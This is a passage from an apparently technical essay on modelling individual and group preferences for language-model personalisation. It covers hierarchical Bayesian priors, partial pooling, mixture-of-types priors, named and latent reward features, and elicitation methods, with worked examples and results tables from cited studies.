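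A second criticism of labels is that they hide differences within groups. Chakraborty and colleagues say that preferences vary greatly between groups defined by race, ethnicity, age and gender. But in the offensiveness data that Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied, belonging to the same demographic group made two people only slightly more likely to agree. This is a good reason not to choose Ana's answers by her label alone. It matters less for an audit, because auditors can report a group's average without assuming that its members agree.

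Roles raise a further problem because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, they may reflect the responsibilities of a situation instead of a stable personal preference. A clinician may want incidence rates at work but a plain explanation when she is ill herself. In the second case, both the label "clinician" and a cluster based on the questions she asked at work would be misleading.

Labels are also a privacy risk. The results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a handful of ordinary descriptors may be enough to single someone out. Leaving out labels doesn't guarantee privacy, because a person's linked choices can reveal something they chose not to state, such as political ideology, which the clusters of Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues largely matched.

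Population-proportional alignment stores the least about each person because it needs neither labels nor rater IDs. But without rater IDs, it can't use repeated answers from the same person to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. A developer who only wants to run an audit can reduce the privacy risk by asking only a small group of volunteers for their labels.

Consent is harder to settle. Someone who fills in a form knows what they have disclosed and can leave a question blank, whereas someone an algorithm assigns to a cluster may never find out. But volunteers can consent only for themselves: the 44 people in the STELA focus groups agreed to discuss a chatbot's responses, and the other members of their communities did not choose them as representatives. The developer can partly address this by treating any group's preferences as a default that each user can see and change. Ana could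 keep the label "patient" and still ask for the incidence rates.

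## Ways of combining the two

A preference model can treat a group label as a default, like a label that users can see and override. For example, it can start a new patient at the average for patients, then move away from that average as the patient makes choices. In other designs, developers name the criteria but learn the weights from comparisons, or add named and latent features together in one reward. They can also use elicited attributes to interpret latent features, or the reverse. Much of the evidence for these designs comes from recommending products, music and quiz questions rather than from language-model alignment.

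### A group average that choices revise

The formula w = Γa gives the same weights to everyone with the same descriptors. A hierarchical model lets members of a group differ:

w ~ N(Γa, Σ)

This means a person's weights come from a normal distribution centred on the average for their descriptors. Σ describes how widely people with the same descriptors vary around that average and which weights tend to rise or fall together. The developer estimates Γ and Σ from people who have already made comparisons. For a newcomer, this distribution is the prior, an estimate made before seeing any of their choices.

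Choices between the plain response A and the clinical response B depend only on the difference between a person's two weights, plain language minus detail. That difference is 2 for the average patient and −1 for Ana. Suppose that the prior has a mean of 2 and a variance of v, and that Ana's n choices, taken alone, give an estimate of −1. Each choice carries information p(1 − p), where p is her probability of picking A. This is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 1/5. The combined estimate weights each source by its precision:

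(2/v − n/5) / (1/v + n/5)

| Comparisons | Estimate if v = 1 | Probability of preferring A | Estimate if v = 4 | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| 20 | −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.82 | 0.31 |

With a variance of 1, the model needs more than ten comparisons before it favours the response that Ana prefers. With a variance of 4, the estimate changes sign at the third. (The formula treats the information per choice as constant. Solving the logistic model exactly moves the first crossing to the ninth comparison and leaves the second at the third.)

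The looser prior makes estimates less accurate for typical patients, because randomness in their choices then affects the estimates more. By the same approximation, raising the variance from 1 to 4 lowers Ana's expected squared error after five comparisons from 2.5 to 1.0, but raises it from 0.23 to 0.87 for a patient who is exactly average. The variance should therefore match how much patients really differ. If the true variance is 1, Ana is three standard deviations from the average, and only about one patient in 740 is as far out in her direction. If it is 4, about one in 15 is. Developers do better to estimate the variance than to guess it, because it affects how many comparisons the model needs before its predictions are right for people like Ana.

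### Partial pooling

Ana's estimate is an example of partial pooling, a weighted compromise between her own data and that of similar people. Partial pooling also helps when crossing descriptors produces cells with few people. The developer first predicts each cell's average by adding up the separate effects of country, age and so on, then combines this prediction with the cell's observed average.

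Suppose that the true cell averages vary around the additive predictions with a variance of 1, and that individuals vary within a cell with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier example. The weight on a cell's own average is then 1 / (1 + 2.25/m), where m is the number of people in the cell. The weight is 0.82 with ten people and 0.47 with two. An empty cell gets the additive prediction, so the model still gives an estimate for a combination that nobody in the data has. But if a cell contains two people who really do differ from the prediction, the estimate leaves out more than half of that difference, which is the same problem Ana had, but for a group.

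The penalty in Reward Basis Decomposition has a similar effect, but it pulls everyone's weights towards one population average, whereas the hierarchical model pulls each person's weights towards the average for their group, such as patients or clinicians. Using group averages can only help if descriptors predict some of the differences in weights. If they don't, the estimated columns of Γ will be nearly equal and the model will behave like one without labels. If individuals hardly differ either, as the tests on Community Alignment suggest, the estimated Σ will be small and each person's estimated weights will stay close to the average, however many choices they make. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether groups or individuals matter, provided there is enough data to estimate both.

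### Groups that contain several types

A normal distribution assumes that members spread out smoothly around one average, but atypical members may resemble one another, in which case a model can identify them much faster. Suppose that 90% of patients have the average weights and 10% have Ana's. Each time a new patient picks the clinical response, this divides the odds that they are an average patient by about six, and each plain choice multiplies those odds by about three. After three clinical choices and one plain choice, the probability that the patient is like Ana has risen from 10% to 89%. The model with two types then gives a probability of 0.34 that this patient prefers the plain response, while a normal prior with the same mean and variance (1.7 and 0.81) still gives 0.65.

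Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, apply this idea to a quiz app at a German university. Their method, CohortMix-TS, finds types of user in an earlier year's answers and records how common each type is in each faculty. It initially treats a new student as a mixture of types in their faculty's proportions, then updates the mixture as the student answers questions and uses it to choose later ones. It aims to pick questions the student will answer correctly, so this evidence comes from outside language-model alignment and doesn't concern stated preferences.

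The most useful test is a simulation in which every label covers two hidden types with opposite needs, in proportions of 65% and 35%. The earlier users only imperfectly resemble the new ones. The table gives the average reward per question, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Use of the label | All users | Minority type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Group average, never revised | 0.585 | 0.400 |
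| Everyone assigned to the likeliest type | 0.609 | 0.506 |
| Mixture of types with fixed proportions | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Mixture of types, revised after each session | 0.669 | 0.653 |

A wrong prior harms atypical members, and here it harmed them badly when the system treated the label as conclusive. With the revised mixture, the minority did slightly better than with no label, so most of the harm came from not revising the estimate.

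This protection depends on how well the earlier users' preferences predict those of new users. When the two were unrelated, the revised mixture still slightly raised the average reward in the first sessions. But Lebedeva and colleagues also measured regret, the reward a user loses over 250 questions compared with the best possible choices. Regret at the 90th percentile was 12 points higher than with no prior, whereas it was 20 points lower when the two groups of users matched fully. A developer who checks only the average would miss this harm, because it falls on the users the system already serves worst.

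Making the prior 40 times stronger raised the early gain from 0.034 to 0.098 when the groups matched, but cut it from 0.033 to 0.015 when they were unrelated.

A 25-day trial with 713 registered participants adds little evidence. The main comparison included only 52 of them and found a larger improvement in correct answers among those who got personalised questions. The difference roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included everyone with answers from both the early and late weeks.

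### Starting estimates from a language model

A developer who has no data on a group can't estimate Γ. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to estimate what a new user is likely to want. The model estimates trade-offs in units it can reason about, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs and each franc lowers a trip's value by 1, each minute of travel lowers it by 0.5. The method uses these numbers as the mean of the prior, then updates the prior with the user's own choices.

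They tested the method on seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, which are again outside language-model alignment. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of 100 test users when it had no earlier choices from them. The last two columns come from hierarchical models that Arcanjo and colleagues fitted to the choices of at least several hundred other people.

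| Choice | No information | Language model, task only | Language model, with descriptors | Other people's choices | Other people's choices, with descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
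| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

The language model's guesses were better than no information on every dataset, but most of their value came from general knowledge of the task. Adding descriptors of the user improved the guesses on three datasets and lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the other four.

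Descriptors also did little for the models that learned from real choices, except on London trips and beer, where they added 7 and 8 points. The London descriptors include whether the household has a car, and the beer descriptors include what the person usually drinks and pays. These facts are closely related to the choice itself, as political attitudes are to a vote. But such descriptors don't always help. Those for car buyers included the vehicles they owned and their attitudes to the environment, and they added almost nothing.

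Measured by prediction loss, the language model's prior was as useful as a survey of between 6 and 40 people. With 25 or more people, the survey's average was at least as good as the language model's on every dataset. A developer with thousands of annotators, as in Community Alignment, would gain little from the language model's guesses about groups the data already cover, but the guesses could still help with a group for which nobody has collected any choices.

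The language model also underestimated its own uncertainty. Its ranges had to be made about 16 times wider before the prior could learn from choices as fast as one with a fixed variance, so the researchers used the fixed variance instead. That variance treats all weights as unrelated. When they replaced it with a Σ estimated from other people's choices, the same starting guesses improved faster on six of the seven datasets. Σ helps because a choice that reveals one weight also shifts the estimates of the weights that usually vary with it.

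### Named criteria with learned weights

Developers can also combine the approaches by naming the features in φ and learning only w. Ana doesn't have to say how much she values detail, and the features have fixed meanings, so the developer can't rotate them to get a different interpretation that fits equally well. The quality of the model then depends on the list of criteria and on how well the scores capture them.

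In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind for Reddit communities. They chose nine attributes of style, such as verbosity, humour and empathy, and ten human values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model rewrote comments to vary each attribute, for example making them more or less formal, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each attribute, a small model then learned to recognise it by comparing pairs of these versions. Finally, a preference model learned how much weight to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments got more net votes.

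The resulting profiles are mostly plausible. Verbosity has its strongest influence in r/AskHistorians, and sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of obeying orders in a harmful way. Some results are harder to explain, such as the importance of empathy in r/dataisbeautiful.

The model predicted 84.9% of choices correctly, averaged over 45 communities. The same kind of model trained without the attributes reached 83.7%. This is a better comparison than GPT-4o, which had no training on Reddit votes and over which the paper's abstract reports a 46.6% relative improvement. Using only the nine style attributes gave 84.5%, and using only the ten values gave 84.4%. Because either list alone captures most of the gain, it is risky to conclude that a community votes by any particular value.

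The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a high weight on verbosity shows that verbosity influences the prediction, but not whether the community likes or dislikes long comments. Li and colleagues checked the direction by correlating verbosity with votes. The correlations were 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs, which agree with the profiles but are weak. The preference model also receives the full text of each comment, so it can predict votes without using the attributes, and training gradually withdraws the attribute information so that the final model can work without it. The profiles therefore describe something that helped during training, and the deployed model's predictions may depend on something else. The researchers warn users against treating the learned attributes as objective truths.

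The list also leaves out qualities such as technical accuracy, which may matter more to historians than any of the 19. Like ComPO, the model describes communities, not their individual members.

### Asking about a few criteria and inferring the rest

A developer can ask an individual about some criteria and infer the rest from other people's answers. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with CAPE, the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. CAPE assumes that a latent variable z, learned from complete profiles of earlier users, explains why some criteria are correlated. In one version, z is the user's type.

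Suppose there are two equally common types of user. In the first, 80% want detail and 70% want figures; in the second, 20% want detail and 10% want figures. Before the system asks a user anything, the probability that the user wants figures is 0.4. If Ana says that she wants detail, the probability that she belongs to the first type rises to 0.8, and the probability that she wants figures rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, even though the system hasn't asked her about figures. CAPE can choose the question whose answer will reveal most about z. A question that both types answer in the same way would reveal nothing about it.

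The criteria keep their names, so Ana can see the inference and correct it. The latent variable only links them.

Bose, Li and colleagues tested the method on problems in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. Each problem had 50 simulated users, who cared about two to four criteria on average. CAPE asked five questions from a list of 15 criteria, and a chatbot then wrote an answer based on the predicted profile. On the scale below, an answer written with no information about the user's preferences scores 0%, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100%.

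| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

CAPE did best throughout, with about 12,000 parameters compared with 8 billion for the language models that asked questions. But the average profile achieved most of the possible gain, and five questions added only 4 to 6 points. Without the links between criteria, asking questions barely improved on the average profile. The links therefore matter more than choosing questions adaptively, which saved about one question per user compared with choosing them at random.

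This is evidence about chatbot responses, but the users were programs with fixed profiles. They answered consistently, and another language model judged the results by the same profiles. Real people's stated criteria may not match their choices, as the weak correlation in PRISM suggests. Inference can also fail for the same reason a group prior can. For example, someone who wants detail but dislikes figures will get figures unless the system asks or the user objects.

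At some point, collecting choices becomes more useful than asking about criteria. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Gharahighehi, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) studied this in music recommendation, again outside language-model alignment. The study used existing ratings by 1,701 people to simulate interviews in which a system asks about either artists or genres, then predicts ratings of other artists. Mixing in questions about genres gave better predictions at first, but from about the 13th question, asking only about artists was better. A genre summarises many artists, so it is informative when the system knows nothing about a person, but it can't express exceptions. The same shift from general questions to specific choices seems likely for chatbots, though the figure of 13 comes from this one dataset.

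### Named and latent features side by side

Any list of criteria may be incomplete, so a developer can add latent features to cover what it misses:

r(x, y) = φ_named(x, y)·β + φ_latent(x, y)·λ

Here β holds a person's weights on the named criteria, and λ holds their weights on the latent features. Adding handmade features to a reward-feature model, as Barreto and colleagues suggest, produces this form. If the latent part improves held-out accuracy a lot, the developer also learns that the list of criteria is missing something people care about.

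Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, provide further evidence from outside language-model alignment by testing such a model on purchases from an online wine shop in Taiwan. They sorted wines into categories by region, grape and price, and treated a category a customer had bought as preferred to one they hadn't. Since people can't buy what they never notice, the method gives more weight to comparisons between rarely seen categories. They tested the model by having it recommend ten categories that were new to the customer. The first column of figures is the share of the customer's new purchases that appeared among the ten, and the second is the share of the ten that the customer bought.

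| Method | New purchases found | Recommendations bought |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes only | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Latent factors only | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Most popular categories for everyone | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| Both parts combined | 9.1% | 3.0% |

The combined model found more than twice as many purchases as either part alone, but each part is a weak baseline because it did far worse than recommending the best-selling items. The combined model beat best-seller recommendations, a fairer baseline, by 1.5 percentage points.

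It's also unclear how far the attribute part of the model was personalised. The paper's general formula gives each customer their own attribute weights. The formula for the wine data gives everyone the same effects for region, grape and price, yet the charts show effects that vary by customer. If the effects were shared, the attributes-only version would have given everyone the same ranking, apart from removing what they had already bought. The result supports combining product information with latent factors, but it can't show how much a customer's stated or measured attribute preferences contribute.

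A language model could use a similar arrangement for people, with a written description of the user and a learned vector for their ID as inputs. In the closest results, from annotation tasks, adding descriptors to ID numbers helped little, but adding them to value profiles usually improved on the profiles alone. The benefit probably depends on whether the two sources contain different information, which a developer can test by removing each in turn.

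### When the latent part absorbs the named part

A combined model can predict well even when its named weights are wrong. Suppose one of the latent features happens to measure detail. Ana's weight of 1.5 on detail can then be split in any way between the named criterion and that feature without changing her reward. If the fit puts 0.5 on the named criterion and 1.0 on the latent feature, the developer will report that she values plain language and detail equally, at 0.5 each, when she actually values detail three times as much. An equal penalty on both weights would split the 1.5 into 0.75 and 0.75, which would still understate how much she values detail.

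The developer can prevent this by fitting the named part first and then fitting the latent part to what remains, or by subtracting from each latent feature whatever the named scores can predict. Both methods give the named criterion the full 1.5.

The named weights can also give an attribute too much credit. If detailed responses usually cite sources, and Ana cares about sources, a model with no criterion for sources will treat her choices as a preference for detail. The latent part can't correct this, because the developer has assigned the overlap between the two parts to the named attribute. Comparisons between responses that are equally detailed but differ in their sources would separate the two preferences, so a combined model still needs varied responses. A developer who wants to tell users why they got an answer should also report how much the named weights change when the latent part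 is added.

### Asking which features mattered

A comparison with a reason attached contains more information than a bare choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use reasons in two ways. First, they ask people to compare single features as well as whole examples, such as the colour of two mushrooms in addition to the mushrooms themselves. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

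(1 − b)·(loss on whole examples) + b·(loss on single features)

The number b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the answers about features count.

Second, they ask which features decided the choice and assume the others were irrelevant. They can then create extra comparisons by swapping the irrelevant features between the two examples and keeping the same winner. If someone prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one because of its colour, they should also prefer a light green mushroom to a heavy red one. With k irrelevant features, one answer yields 2ᵏ − 1 new comparisons, so five such features would give 32 comparisons, including the original.

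Peng and colleagues report that in two tasks, picking mushrooms and booking flights, the method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than using choices alone. They found no significant increase in effort for people who answered the extra questions. Neither task involves judging a chatbot's responses, where features are harder to separate. A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms, but making a clinical answer plainer may also remove some of its detail.

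The assumption that unmentioned features don't matter is a bigger problem. Suppose that Ana repeatedly compares A, which is plain, with B, which is detailed. She picks B 73% of the time and always names detail as the reason. Because she never mentions plain language, the method swaps that feature between the responses. This creates comparisons between a response that is both plain and detailed and one that is neither, and the method assumes that she would still pick the detailed one 73% of the time. Fitting both sets of comparisons gives weights of 0 for plain language and 1 for detail, and the extra data make the estimate of 0 look more certain. Ana's real weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so she would actually pick the response with both qualities 88% of the time.

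A more cautious developer would use the reasons as a prior instead. When someone names detail as a reason but doesn't mention plain language, the developer could raise the expected weight on detail and move the expected weight on plain language closer to zero. The prior would need enough variance for later choices to correct both weights. The developer could try this on chatbot responses with the written explanations in Community Alignment, after matching each explanation to a criterion.

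### Naming features after training

A developer can also work in the opposite order, learning the features from comparisons and then naming them. To name a latent feature, the developer can collect pairs of responses that differ strongly on it, ask a language model what distinguishes the responses in each pair, and treat the answer as a candidate criterion. If the name is accurate, the developer can ask Ana about the feature, and a new user can state a preference on it before making any choices.

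A language model can easily give a latent feature a fluent name that is wrong. It is given only a few examples, which may share several qualities. It may also name a quality that seems likely to matter to people. A developer who relies on a name that fits the examples can therefore end up with a different feature from the one that predicted people's choices.

A feature's name has to predict choices without the feature itself. To test this, a developer can give new raters only the name and its definition, have them score new responses, and predict choices from those scores. The developer can then calculate the share of the feature's predictive information that the name preserves, using the same method as for value profiles. If the share is only 30%, that is too little to justify telling users that the chatbot uses that criterion. The feature may still help predict choices, so the developer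 can keep it in the latent part without a name.

Even an accurate name for a latent feature doesn't show that people would endorse it as a criterion. If the feature measures flattery, for example, users may choose flattering responses without wanting a chatbot to aim for them. Once the feature has a name, the developer can ask users whether they endorse it.
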